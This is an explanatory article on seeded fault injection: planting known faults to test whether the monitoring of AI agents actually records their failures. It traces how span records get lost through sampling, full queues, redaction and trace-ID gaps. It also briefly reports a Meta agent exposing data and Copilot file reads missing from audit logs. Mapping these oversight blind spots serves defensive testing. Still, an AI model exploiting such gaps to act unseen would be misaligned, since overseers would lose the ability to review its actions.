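# Seeded fault injection: testing whether an AI system's monitoring records its failures

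## What is seeded fault injection, and what does it test?

Seeded fault injection is a method for checking whether a software system's monitoring records the system's failures. A tester plants harmless, known faults in a test environment, keeps a separate list of what went wrong and when, and then looks for each fault in the stored logs. The idea goes back to programming practice in the early 1970s, and to air defence before that. It is particularly useful to teams that run AI agents, because an agent can fail partway through a task and still produce a fluent, finished-looking answer.

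Suppose an employee asks a company's AI assistant how long a certain supplier accepts returns. The assistant is an LLM agent, a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses and carries out steps, usually by calling tools such as a search engine or a database. The model calls the search tool, but the search service doesn't reply. After ten seconds, the tool's code catches the timeout and returns an empty list of results. The model still answers "thirty days", based on its training data, although the supplier cut the period to fourteen days last spring. The operations team's dashboard shows the run in green, with every step complete.

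That dashboard displays telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself: logs (time-stamped messages), metrics (counts and measurements, such as errors per minute) and traces. A trace is the record of one run and consists of spans, each of which records the timing, status and content of one step. Instrumentation is the code that creates log entries and spans, and the backend is the service that receives, stores and displays them. Teams can produce and send telemetry with OpenTelemetry, an open standard and set of libraries. The observability pipeline is everything between an event in the system and the stored record that someone can query.

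In the example, nothing in the pipeline broke. The instrumentation opened a span when the search began, closed it when the tool's code returned, and marked it "success" because the code had returned normally. The span then reached the backend. An engineer who opened it might wonder about the duration of exactly ten seconds and the empty list, but a working search can also be slow or find nothing. This is a silent failure, one that the telemetry shows as a success or does not show at all.

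Evidence of a silent failure is missing from the logs, so the tester needs to know from some other source that the failure took place. The simplest way to know is to cause it. A seeded fault is a harmless fault that the tester plants, so its type, time and place are known. Here it could be a stand-in search service that withholds its reply to the agent's first request. The tester then looks for a delivered record, which is an entry that the backend will return after the run is over. A line that appeared only on a developer's screen doesn't count, and neither does an entry that was still in a machine's memory when the machine shut down.

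### Four questions

"The monitoring caught it" can mean several different things, and a seeded test is only informative if the tester keeps them apart.

A planned fault may never happen. If the model answers the returns question without searching, the stand-in service gets no request and the planted timeout never fires. A seeded fault's activation is the moment it takes effect, and the tester lists each activation in an activation record. The tester must keep this record outside the pipeline under test, because a fault in the pipeline could otherwise erase both the log entry and the proof that the entry should exist.

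**Did a record arrive?** The tester searches the backend for a record of this particular fault. The recording rate is the share of activated faults that have such a record. Records can be lost on the way, for instance when a process crashes before it sends its last spans, or when a team stores only a sample of its traces to save money.

**Does the record show a failure?** In the example, the search span arrived intact but had the wrong status. A patient reader could work out from the span that a timeout had occurred, but the evidence was not in any field that a query for failed steps would check. How much a record must contain to "show" a failure is partly a judgement, which the tester should make before the run.

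**Did anyone or anything respond?** A detector is a person, rule or model that reads telemetry and flags failures. An alert rule might page an engineer, or a reviewer might open the trace. The agent can also respond without using the telemetry, by retrying the search or telling the user that it found nothing, so a response doesn't prove that the failure was recorded.

The same planted timeout can lead to quite different answers:

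| What happens in the test run | Did the fault occur? | Did a record arrive? | Does it show a failure? | Did anything respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent answers without searching | No | – | – | – |
| The search times out and the process exits before sending the span | Yes | No | – | No |
| The search times out and the span arrives with the status "success" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The search times out and the span arrives with an error status that no alert rule covers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
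| The search times out, the agent retries successfully, and the code logs only the retry | Yes | No | – | Yes |

A fault that never fired, a lost span, a mislabelled span and a missing alert rule can all result in no alarm. Someone who checked only for an alarm couldn't tell them apart, even though they need very different repairs. The case in the last row is easy to overlook because the user gets a correct answer and no one complains. But the team would want to know if the search service was timing out on one request in five, and they couldn't find that out from the stored records.

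Testers also need a clean control, a run with the same input and no seeded fault. If the search span has an error status in the clean run too, the error status in the seeded run is weak evidence that the instrumentation detected the fault.

### Radar operators and "bebugging"

Gerald Weinberg's book *The Psychology of Computer Programming* introduced to programming the practice of planting errors to see whether someone finds them. IEEE Computer Society's *Gerald M. Weinberg* (1995), a biographical page, dates the book to 1971, though references disagree by a year. Weinberg worried about overconfident programmers and suggested a system that would introduce random errors into a program under test, store their location and nature, and hide both from the programmer. The rate at which the programmer found the planted errors would be used to estimate the rate at which he was finding the real ones.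 Weinberg called this "bebugging" and meant it for training, motivating and evaluating people.

He borrowed it from SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a Cold War air-defence system. Volmar (2019) explains in *The Computer in the Garbage Can* that SAGE gathered data from a network of radar stations at large direction centres, where digital computers assisted human operators. An operator might watch a screen for eight hours waiting for something that rarely appeared, such as an unidentified aircraft. According to Weinberg, performance tests showed that operators needed a certain number of artificial events to stay alert. Because the system generated these events, it could also record how many each operator caught.

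The activation record descends directly from the hidden list of planted errors. The older methods, however, tested the people watching for errors. SAGE's false signals tested whether an operator responded to a blip that was certainly on the screen. Seeded fault injection, in the sense used here, first tests whether the monitoring recorded the fault at all. Weinberg also saw the problem of unreadable records. The IEEE Computer Society page quotes his complaint that dumps, the raw printouts of a computer's memory, turned to gibberish just when the programmer most needed the information.

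Weinberg also conceded that nobody can imitate a real bug as well as a radar system can imitate a real aircraft. This is still a weakness of the method, and it matters most when testers try to estimate the number of unseen faults from seeded ones, as Harlan Mills of IBM set out to do in 1972.

### Chaos engineering and mutation testing

Two better-known techniques also plant faults, and it is easy to assume that a team which uses either has already tested its logs.

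In chaos engineering, engineers deliberately disrupt a system, often the live one, by shutting down servers, slowing the network or using up memory, usually to find out whether the service survives. A chaos experiment on the returns assistant would block the search service and check that users still get acceptable answers within a reasonable time. A recording test would block it in the same way, then check the backend for a record of the failure. An agent can pass either test and fail the other. If it retries the search and succeeds, it passes the chaos experiment but may leave no record of the fault, and if it crashes, it fails the chaos experiment but passes the recording test as long as it leaves a complete error trace.

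The two tests also rest on different assumptions. Engineers running a chaos experiment commonly judge the outcome from their dashboards, so they rely on the telemetry being accurate. If it drops errors, the system looks more resilient than it is. Seeded fault injection tests the telemetry itself, so it needs an independent list of what happened. A team can get both results from one set of disruptions if it keeps such a list and checks the telemetry for each fault afterwards.

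Mutation testing, which Richard Lipton proposed as a student in 1971, grades a test suite, the collection of automatic checks that programmers run on their code. A tool makes a small change to the program, for example turning "if a and b" into "if a or b", and runs the suite on the altered version, the mutant. If some check fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants}}$$

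The recording rate is a similar ratio, recorded faults divided by activated faults. The two measures differ in how the change is detected. A test suite checks the program's output against a known right answer before release. A log entry comes with no right answer, and someone has to be able to interpret it later, perhaps after months, without knowing that anything went wrong.

Mutation testing shows why some faults should be left out of the denominator when calculating a detection rate. A check kills the mutant above only if it reaches the altered line with inputs for which "and" and "or" give different results (such as a true and b false), and the wrong value reaches an output that the check examines. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no check could kill them, and counting them as misses would make a good suite look bad. Seeded faults that are never activated cause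 a similar problem, so testers count only activated faults.

### Why the records matter for AI, and what EU law requires

Once an agent has acted, its records are often the only account of what it did. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Investigators of such an incident need to establish which data the agent touched, in what order, and whether an earlier step had already failed. A missing span leaves their account incomplete, but a span that falsely records "success" is arguably worse, because it can lead them to rule out the step that went wrong.

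The people who oversee agents while they run depend on the same data. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that regulators and developers now count on real-time monitoring that does not yet exist in any mature form. Storing every model call and tool call is expensive, and the data for a single task may sit with several companies that don't share it. They advise logging selectively and watching high-stakes agents more closely than, say, one that summarises meeting notes. That seems sensible, but it also gives a team one more reason to test its monitoring, because selective logging may leave out some failures.

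In the European Union, logging is also becoming a legal duty. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk. A summary in the National Law Review gives AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples, so whether an agent falls under the duty depends on what it is for. Under the European Commission's *Article 12* text, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

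- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may undergo a substantial modification
- the monitoring that providers carry out once a system is on the market
- the monitoring that deployers, the organisations using the system, carry out in operation.

Article 12 prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. None of these items is a failure. For every other high-risk system, the article leaves open which events are relevant. A timed-out search in a hiring agent could well qualify if it might lead to a risky decision, but the text doesn't mention tool errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues more broadly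 that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. If that is right, even a perfect recording rate for timeouts and crashes would leave out much of what an investigator needs.

The duty does not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, a table by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, shows the deadline moving from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 and lists automatic logging among the affected duties. Systems already on the market when their deadline arrives are covered only if their design changes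 significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Article 12 of the Act doesn't require anyone to test the logs. The European Commission's *Article 9* text, on risk management, comes closer. It requires testing to ensure that high-risk systems comply with all the requirements in their section of the Act, which includes Article 12. The provider must test before the system goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance. A recording rate with a minimum value would fit that description quite well, but the Act doesn't require one. On a plain reading, a provider might run the system normally, see log entries appear, and consider the logging tested, and the returns assistant would pass that test. The Omnibus did not change this, since its amendments, which Future of Life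 Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in order, don't change either article.

Technical standards may eventually fill in the detail. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, has clauses on how to identify the events to log, how to store and protect the logs, and what to document. None of the clause titles in its table of contents mentions testing, though a clause could still require it. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that a finished European standard of this kind gives providers who follow it a presumption of conformity with the Act, so its wording will probably shape what companies do. In June 2026, neither the European draft nor its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 24970, was final.

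## Where can the record of a failure get lost?

In a slightly more realistic version of the opening example, the returns assistant's agent runs in one process and its search tool runs on a separate tool server, which looks up suppliers in a database. Both programs create spans with an OpenTelemetry library and send them to a collector, a service that gathers telemetry from many programs and forwards it to the backend. If the database stops responding and the search fails, the record of that failure can be lost at any step between the tool server's code and the engineer's screen.

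### Before a record exists

A tracing library records only the steps that someone has instrumented, either by hand or with a plug-in that covers every tool. Agent frameworks differ in how much tracing they include. According to a guide by the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), OpenHands has tracing built in, OpenClaw offers an official plug-in, and Hermes mostly keeps transcripts but has an optional plug-in for traces. A team that adds its own search tool to any of them may well leave it without a span.

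OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* specification requires a disabled tracer (the object that creates spans) to accept every call and do nothing. It also recommends that libraries return do-nothing tracers after a program shuts down its tracing. The tool server could therefore keep opening and closing spans without producing any data or an error message.

Instrumentation can also cover every component and still miss failures between them, as Jarmak points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Shah and Kathrotia describe several such gaps in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Agent traces usually contain the prompts and the tool calls, but not what the surrounding code changed as it moved information between the model's context, its long-term memory and its sub-agents. For example, when a conversation gets too long, many agents replace the older part with a summary.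 On one benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. Suppose the employee had said at the start that only the current contract counts. If the summary omits this, the assistant may quote the old one, even though the summarising step and all the tool calls succeeded. The paper also cites a study that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never timestamps, so a search that took exactly ten seconds would look the same as one that took a tenth of a second.

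If the span does exist, it may still be marked "success", as in the opening example, because the tool's code turned the timeout into an empty list. Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the current version of the specification, requires a server to answer each request with either a result or an error, and a result of type "complete" means that the request succeeded. The server returns the empty list as "complete", so the agent's own instrumentation will record a success, however careful it is.

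The agent might instead time out before the server answers. MCP doesn't yet define an error code for a timeout raised by the client library, so two libraries can label the same event differently, and an alert rule written for one may miss the other's timeouts. A later section covers how often software catches a fault and never logs it.

A vendor's documentation also doesn't prove that a record exists. Datadog Security Labs found that certain changes to an agent's settings in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, produced no entry in the activity log, although Microsoft listed them as logged.

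### Trace identifiers across agents and tools

The agent and the tool server each create spans. The backend can join these into one trace only if they carry the same trace ID, so the agent has to send the trace ID with its request. It usually does this in a short line of text called `traceparent`, which holds the trace ID, the ID of the calling span, and a flag that shows whether the sender is keeping the trace.

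If the request contains a valid trace ID, the tool server's library uses it. Otherwise the library generates a new one, and the database error may reach the backend intact but in a separate trace. An engineer who opens the agent's run then sees a search that found nothing, with no link to the error that explains why.

The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 standardizes the identifiers' names by reserving `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` in request metadata for OpenTelemetry. According to AAIF, several MCP libraries were already passing identifiers informally. The fixed names should let one trace follow a call from the agent through the tool server to whatever the server calls next.

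Sending the identifiers is still optional, though. The specification's format rules for them apply only "when present", so a client that never sends a trace ID complies fully. By contrast, every request must include the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a server must reject a request that leaves them out. The server is unlikely to work out the link by itself, because the protocol is now stateless, which means a server shouldn't infer anything from earlier requests, even those on the same connection.

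Retries can hide a failure in a similar way. According to the changes Model Context Protocol (2026) lists for this version, if a response stream breaks, the client loses the request and must send it again with a new request ID. If the retry succeeds, someone who looks up the second ID finds a successful call and no sign of the first attempt. A shared trace ID would connect the two.

Agents that delegate work face the same problem on a larger scale. AAIF suggests giving each sub-agent its own trace and recording a link from the parent when the sub-agent starts. But OpenTelemetry libraries may discard links above a limit, by default 128 per span. An orchestrating agent that started 200 sub-agents from a single span could lose its links to 72 of them, making any failures they recorded harder to find.

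MCP also has a second route for reporting failures, in which a tool server sends log messages to the client through the protocol itself. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) deprecates this feature, which stays in the specification for at least twelve months. The server must not send log messages about a request unless that request names a minimum severity, and even then it may send none. The specification recommends OpenTelemetry instead or, for servers that run as a local process, standard error, the text stream where programs write error messages. The documentation for the Model Context Protocol library in Python says that nothing within the protocol replaces the old feature. A line on standard error becomes a delivered record only if another program collects it, so a team that relied on protocol messages needs to set up that collection and test it.

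### Sampling at the start of a trace and after its end

Large systems produce more traces than their owners want to pay for, so many teams keep only a sample. Whether the trace of a failure is kept depends on when the system chooses the sample.

Head sampling chooses at the start. In its common form, the library treats part of the random trace ID as a number and keeps the trace if the number falls within a set share of the range, say 5%. Programs that apply the same rule to the same ID reach the same verdict, so they keep or discard the trace as a whole. But when the employee's question arrives, the search hasn't happened yet, and the sampler can't know that it will fail. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* guide concedes that head sampling alone cannot ensure that all traces with errors survive. If the sampler keeps a share $p$ of traces and a fault affects $n$ separate runs, the chance that none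 of the affected runs reaches the backend is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, a fault that affects ten runs has about a 60% chance of leaving no stored record. It would have to affect 59 runs for the team to have a 95% chance of storing at least one.

The guide justifies small samples on the grounds that, in a high-volume system, 1% of the data can represent the rest very accurately. That is true of typical response times, which are similar in the discarded traces, but it doesn't help an investigator who needs the trace of one particular run. The guide advises against sampling where a system produces only tens of small traces per second or fewer, or where regulation forbids dropping data. Many agent deployments probably fall below that volume.

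A team can also lose spans because of someone else's sampling decision. By default, an OpenTelemetry library keeps every trace it starts itself and follows the caller's decision for the rest. If the agent's request is flagged "not sampled", a tool server with default settings discards its own error span. The engineers who run the server might reasonably believe they store everything, since they never turned sampling on.

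Tail sampling decides whether to keep a trace after all or most of its spans have arrived, usually in the collector, so it can keep every trace that contains an error. An example OpenTelemetry configuration keeps all traces with the status "ERROR" and a random 25% of traces. This reliably keeps only the failures that carry the right status. The returns assistant's failed search is marked "success", so only the random rule applies to it, and the sampler deletes about three out of four such traces.

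If an agent is slow, its error may also reach the sampler too late. The sampler in the example makes its decision ten seconds after the first span of a trace arrives. Suppose the model's first step ends two seconds into the run and its span reaches the collector almost at once. The search then starts and times out ten seconds later, and its span takes a few more seconds to leave the process. By then the sampler has already decided, so even a correct error status can't affect whether the trace is kept. A longer wait helps, but the sampler must then hold more unfinished traces in memory. OpenTelemetry warns that an overloaded tail sampler may have to fall back on cruder methods, and that some very busy systems put a head sampler in front of it. In those systems, a "keep all errors" rule covers only the traces that the head sampler happened to let through.

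### Full buffers and dead processes

A program that sent each span over the network the moment it ended would make a lot of small requests, so OpenTelemetry libraries offer a batching processor, which puts finished spans in a queue and sends them in groups. The specification sets these defaults:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Maximum spans in the queue | 2,048 |
| Longest wait between two exports | 5 seconds |
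| Maximum spans in one batch | 512 |
| Time before the processor cancels an export | 30 seconds |

When the queue is full, the processor drops further spans. The Go version in OpenTelemetry's *batch_span_processor.go* has the same defaults and also drops spans, unless the programmer sets it to make the application wait. Dropping is a sensible default because few teams want a customer's request to hang when logging is slow, but people should know that it happens.

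The processor runs one export at a time. If the collector accepts a connection and then hangs, nothing else leaves the process for up to 30 seconds, and the queue overflows if the program produces more than about 68 spans per second (2,048 divided by 30). A single agent won't reach that rate, because each model call takes a while, but a server running a few hundred agents at once might. Overflow is also more likely during a network fault, because a fault that makes the search time out can also cut off the collector, and retries then produce extra spans while none can leave. The lost spans may therefore differ from the ones that arrived. Shah and Kathrotia add that an attacker who controls what an agent reads could try to overflow a log buffer on purpose, and they regard such flooding as an open problem.

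Everything in the queue is lost if the process dies. With the default settings, this can include the last five seconds of work, the part an investigator most wants to see after a crash. An orderly shutdown sends the remaining spans first, although it may time out. A process that the operating system kills for using too much memory cannot send them. Some cloud services suspend a program as soon as it has answered a request, and OpenTelemetry says that the program should explicitly flush the queue before it finishes in this case.

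Flushing doesn't help with a step that is still running, because the processors export only finished spans. If someone kills the agent because the search has hung for ten minutes, the search has no end time and its span never enters the queue. The backend may show the model call before the search and nothing after it. This kind of hang is a clear failure, but it can leave less evidence than a step that fails in a second.

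The collector also has its own queue, where it holds data when the backend is unreachable and retries at increasing intervals. According to OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency* guide, the queue often holds 1,000 batches by default, and the collector drops a batch after five minutes of retrying. Which limit is reached first depends on traffic. If 40 programs each send a batch every five seconds and the collector queues them as they arrive, the queue receives eight batches per second and fills in about two minutes. The collector then rejects new data, and after five minutes it also starts dropping the oldest batches.

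A collector that crashes loses whatever it held in memory. Teams can have it write its queue to disk first, which protects the data unless the disk fails or fills up. They can also route the data through a message queue such as Kafka, which stores it until the queue's retention period ends. The guide also lists misconfiguration, since a wrong setting in a receiver or exporter can stop the flow of data entirely without affecting the agent. A backend may also reject or discard data it receives, for example because an ingestion header is missing.

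The collector publishes counts of its own failed sends and the length of its queue, and the guide recommends watching both. These figures cover only data that reached the collector, so they will look normal even if the agent's process dropped the span or never created it.

### What the stored record still contains

A span can arrive and still be useless if redaction has removed the evidence of a failure. Tool arguments and results often contain personal data or passwords, so AAIF sensibly advises teams to remove sensitive content as early as they can, ideally before it leaves the machine. But if the redaction code replaces every tool result with the same placeholder, an empty result looks like a full one. In the returns example, this would hide the empty list, which was one of only two clues to the timeout. AAIF's sample span avoids the problem by hiding the arguments and keeping a short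 summary of the result, with the number of items returned.

Redaction rules can also remove details from the error message. MCP's rules for log messages forbid internal system details that could help an attacker, yet the specification's example of an error message includes the host name and port of a database that could not be reached. A strict filter might well delete both, and the engineer would then know that a connection had failed but not which one.

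Size limits can also remove the record of a failure. By default, an OpenTelemetry library may discard events within a span after the first 128, and programs commonly store exceptions as events. If an agent retries a step 150 times inside one span and records each attempt as an event, the library can keep the first 128 and discard the rest, including the last, which might be the only one with a different cause. The library should print a warning about this, at most once per span, in its own log, but that log may not reach the backend. Teams can also cap the length of text fields, which cuts off an error message at the end of a long tool result.

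A record can also be deleted before anyone notices the failure, because backends keep data only for a set retention period. The employee who heard "thirty days" may not discover the mistake until the supplier refuses a return weeks later. If the backend keeps traces for two weeks, even a complete record will be gone by then.

Finally, the engineer's query can miss a record that was stored. A query for steps with an error status misses the failed search in the returns example, and a query by the agent's trace ID misses anything the tool server stored under a different ID. A filter on a field name misses records from any program that uses another name for that field. In each case the backend returns an empty list, as the search tool did, and the engineer may conclude that nothing went wrong.

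### Two cases at Microsoft

In September 2024, Microsoft lost security logs belonging to some of its cloud customers. The problem began at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, according to the company's preliminary review, which is quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. Microsoft had rolled out a fix for a bug in its log collection service, and the fix triggered a different bug in its monitoring agents, which are background programs that forward logs, not AI agents. As a result, some of them could no longer upload logs.

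Those agents kept collecting entries and stored them in a local cache. In a passage of the review that Digitpatrox reproduces, Microsoft explains that if the cache filled up before a restart, the agent overwrote its oldest entries, which nobody can recover. Microsoft took a few days to notice the problem, and the malfunction lasted until 19 September. OpenTelemetry's batching processor drops the newest entries instead, which isn't obviously better, because it loses the end of an outage rather than the start.

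Customers had very little evidence that logs were missing. The notice that Business Insider obtained said that the fault had not affected the uptime of any customer-facing service. Cybersecurity Dive lists Entra, which manages sign-ins, and the security products Sentinel, Purview and Defender for Cloud among those affected, and describes the loss as partial. An administrator would have seen a working log screen with too few entries. The notice, as quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft says it has lost 'weeks' worth of security logs for some products*, warned of "potential gaps in security related logs or events" that might affect customers' ability to detect threats. But a customer who received no alert could not tell from its absence whether there had been no threat or the alert had failed. In Heimdal Security's service-by-service list, about the only visible sign of the fault is that reports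 in Power Platform, a set of business tools, might not match each other. Microsoft may also not have notified every affected customer, since the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of at least two companies that had lost data and had not heard from Microsoft.

A customer could have spotted the gap within hours by making one harmless failed sign-in every hour and checking the logs for each one, provided the sign-ins passed through an affected agent. The same check would have helped the following year. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) reports a Microsoft notice that sign-in events from Entra did not reach Defender for Cloud Apps, another Microsoft security product, between 17 February and 17 November 2025.

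In the second case, a log entry arrived without the file access it should have recorded. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can read and summarise a company's files. Normally, when it reads a file for someone, the audit log shows the access. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the software company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes opened a file and returned its contents without the access appearing in the log, as he describes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Heise's *AI assistant* article adds that requests phrased in a certain way produced an empty log entry. According to Heise, Microsoft fixed the flaw in August without informing customers or the public.

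A customer checking the audit log would have seen that someone had used Copilot, but not which file it had read. An investigator who wanted to know who had read the annual report would probably have searched for the report's name and found nothing. No tool had failed, and the read worked as intended, but a seeded test would treat it like a fault. A tester who checked only whether a record arrived might have passed the audit log. Korman noticed the missing file name because he already knew which file Copilot had opened, and an activation record preserves that knowledge.

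OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) mentions no direct harm. This is only weak evidence that none occurred, because anyone looking for harm would have started with the audit log, which may not have recorded the access.

### A seeded fault for each stage

Each of these losses calls for a different planted fault.

| Stage | Typical loss | Seeded fault that would expose it |
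|---|---|---|
| Instrumentation | No span covers the step | Make each tool fail in turn with its own distinctive error |
| Error handling | The code catches the exception and returns a normal-looking result | Connect the tool to a stand-in database that never replies |
| Trace identifiers | The tool server's error sits in a separate trace | Return an error from the tool server, then look for it starting from the agent's trace |
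| Head sampling | The sampler discards the trace before the failure happens | Repeat one fault in several hundred runs with fresh trace IDs, and compare the stored share with the sampling rate |
| Tail sampling | The sampler sees a success, or decides too early | Plant one fault that ends with the status "success", and one that ends after the sampler's waiting time |
| Queue in the process | A full queue drops new spans | Pause the collector, produce more than 2,048 spans, then trigger the fault |
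| Process exit | Unsent and unfinished spans disappear | Kill the process one second after a fault, and in another run while the failing call is still open |
| Collector | Its queue fills, its retries run out, or it crashes | Trigger a fault, then block the backend for longer than the retry limit; in another run, crash the collector while the record is waiting |
| Redaction and size limits | The span arrives without the evidence | Put a harmless marker in the error message, at the end of a long tool result |
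| Retention | The backend deletes the record before anyone needs it | Look for the same fault again after the longest delay at which the team might investigate |
| Query | The record exists, but the usual search skips it | Trigger a fault whose record is known to be stored, then run the team's everyday search for failures |

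## How is a seeded test built and run?

A seeded test begins with a written list of claims about what the pipeline records, each specific enough that a test result could prove it wrong. For the returns assistant, one claim might be that when a supplier search times out, the backend holds a span for that search within two minutes, in the same trace as the employee's question, with an error status and "timeout" as the error type. "We log tool errors" would be too vague. A team can draw claims from its alert rules, its vendor's documentation, or a list of what an investigator would need. For each claim, the team then chooses at least one fault that could prove it false.

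OpenTelemetry's conventions supply the wording for many claims. Under *Recording errors*, an operation has failed if it throws an exception or returns an error in another way, such as an error code. Its span should then have the status "Error" and an `error.type` field. If the operation ends without an error, the instrumentation must leave the status unset, so a green "success" on a dashboard may mean only that no code reported a problem.

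One of these recommendations is that an error should not appear on an operation's span if the code retries or handles it so that the operation can finish gracefully. In the opening example, the search tool caught its timeout and returned an empty list, so its span arguably follows the convention by showing no error. The rule makes sense for a harmless retry, but the team still needs a record of the timeout somewhere. It could claim one on a separate span for the database call, which did fail, or in a log entry. OpenTelemetry's own code sample logs a handled exception at the "debug" level and leaves the span's status unchanged. Many production systems discard debug entries, so a claim that the log records the timeout also needs a test.

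### Choosing the faults

Six faults cover most of what can go wrong in a single tool call.

| Fault | How to plant it | Record to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A stand-in service accepts the request and never replies | A span about as long as the time limit, with the status "Error" and the error type "timeout" |
| Error response | The stand-in returns an error code; in another run, it returns a normal response with an error flag | A span with the status "Error" and an error type, in both runs |
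| Empty result | The stand-in returns a valid reply with no items | A span without an error, plus the number of items if the team claims to record it |
| Truncated reply | The stand-in cuts its reply off halfway | An error from the code that reads the reply, if the cut breaks the format; otherwise only the stored length or content can show it |
| Altered value | The stand-in returns "thirty days" where the test contract has "fourteen" | A span without an error, plus the altered value if the team claims to store results |
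| Process killed before sending | The tester kills the tool server one second after a call fails | The exit, in the log of whatever program supervises the process, and the failed call in the agent's own span |

The error response needs two versions because software can handle one correctly and miss the other. In November 2025, jboolean (2025), a contributor to Datadog's tracing code, submitted a fix for MCP tool calls that returned an error but whose spans were not marked as errors. The MCP library lets a tool report an error in two ways, and the tracing code did not detect the one that puts an error flag inside the response. A test that planted only the other kind would have passed despite the bug.

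OpenTelemetry usually doesn't count an empty, shortened or altered reply as an error, because nothing throws an exception or returns an error code. The recorded content might reveal the fault, but OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes tool arguments and results optional fields that a team has to switch on, and warns that they may contain sensitive information. With the default settings, the span for a false "thirty days" therefore looks the same as the span for a correct "fourteen". A team may accept this to protect privacy, but it shouldn't then claim that an investigator could reconstruct what the agent read. These conventions are still in development and, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice, now have their own repository, so a claim based on them should name the version.

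When a test kills a process, the evidence has to come from a program that keeps running. *Visibility Challenge*, a proposal on OpenTelemetry's GitHub pages, would have libraries export unfinished spans at intervals, which would leave a partial record of a call that was in progress when the process stopped.

Faults can also affect the work around a tool call. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, adds coordination failures, such as lost or duplicate messages between agents, and business process disruptions, such as a late approval or a changed input format. According to AWS, teams miss the business process disruptions most often, because every component responds and the system looks healthy. These disruptions are hard to record for the same reason. If an approval never comes, there may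 be no failed operation, and so no obvious span on which to record the error.

### Where to put the injector

The injector is the code that causes the fault. It belongs at a boundary where the agent hands work to a tool, the model, another agent, or a guardrail (a check that blocks inputs or actions that break a policy). There, the tester can change one message without changing the agent's code.

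An injector inside the program can raise a timeout error instead of making the tool call. This is quick to set up, but it skips the real network client and any instrumentation inside it. A stand-in at the far end of the connection makes the client time out and raise its own error, which tests more of the code involved in a real timeout. AgentChaos, a tool for testing how well agents cope with faults, works at the HTTP layer, where programs exchange web requests. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* lists 65 fault configurations, none of which requires changes to the agent's code. AgentChaos can also save its own trace of the run, but a fault that appears there may still be missing from the team's backend, so the tester has to check both.

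The injector's position relative to the instrumentation determines which records can show the fault. If the injector changes "fourteen" to "thirty" between the tool server and the agent, the tool server's record will correctly contain "fourteen", and only the agent's record can contain the altered value. A tester who checked only the tool server's record would wrongly blame the pipeline for missing a change made after the server sent its result. *Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026) requires testers to report the injector's position. It is an Internet-Draft, which is a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not a standard.

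A seeded test should include a guardrail check that doesn't respond, since some agents carry on when this happens. The record should then show that the check never ran. Monitoring products may store guardrail decisions in a searchable field. For example, Waxell's *MCP Span Attributes Reference* gives a query that finds every tool call with the decision "block". This query would miss a check that timed out, because that check didn't block anything.

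### Keeping the fault harmless

An agent whose search fails may try something else, such as emailing the supplier or editing a shared file. The tester therefore has to replace every tool the agent can reach, not just the one with the fault, with a stub, a simple stand-in that has no effect outside the test. The suppliers, contracts and employees should all be invented, which also lets the team store full tool results during the test without exposing anyone.

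The agent may also retry for a long time, and each attempt can require a model call. Small faults sometimes have much larger effects. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that delayed a single model call by one second in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. Runs took 48 seconds longer on average. The median increase was about 14 seconds, so a few very slow runs pulled up the average, and the paper doesn't report how much ChatDev's running time varies without a fault. Even so, a tester should limit the number of retries, the number of model calls and the total running time. The retry limit should be no lower than the one in production, because a lower limit would change the behaviour being tested.

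The tester also needs a way to switch the fault off without the agent's cooperation, ideally with a timer that does it if the test program crashes. Gaikwad's draft requires that the injector can remove a fault and restore the original configuration, that the test environment is isolated from production traffic, and that nobody can reach the injector from the systems that control production.

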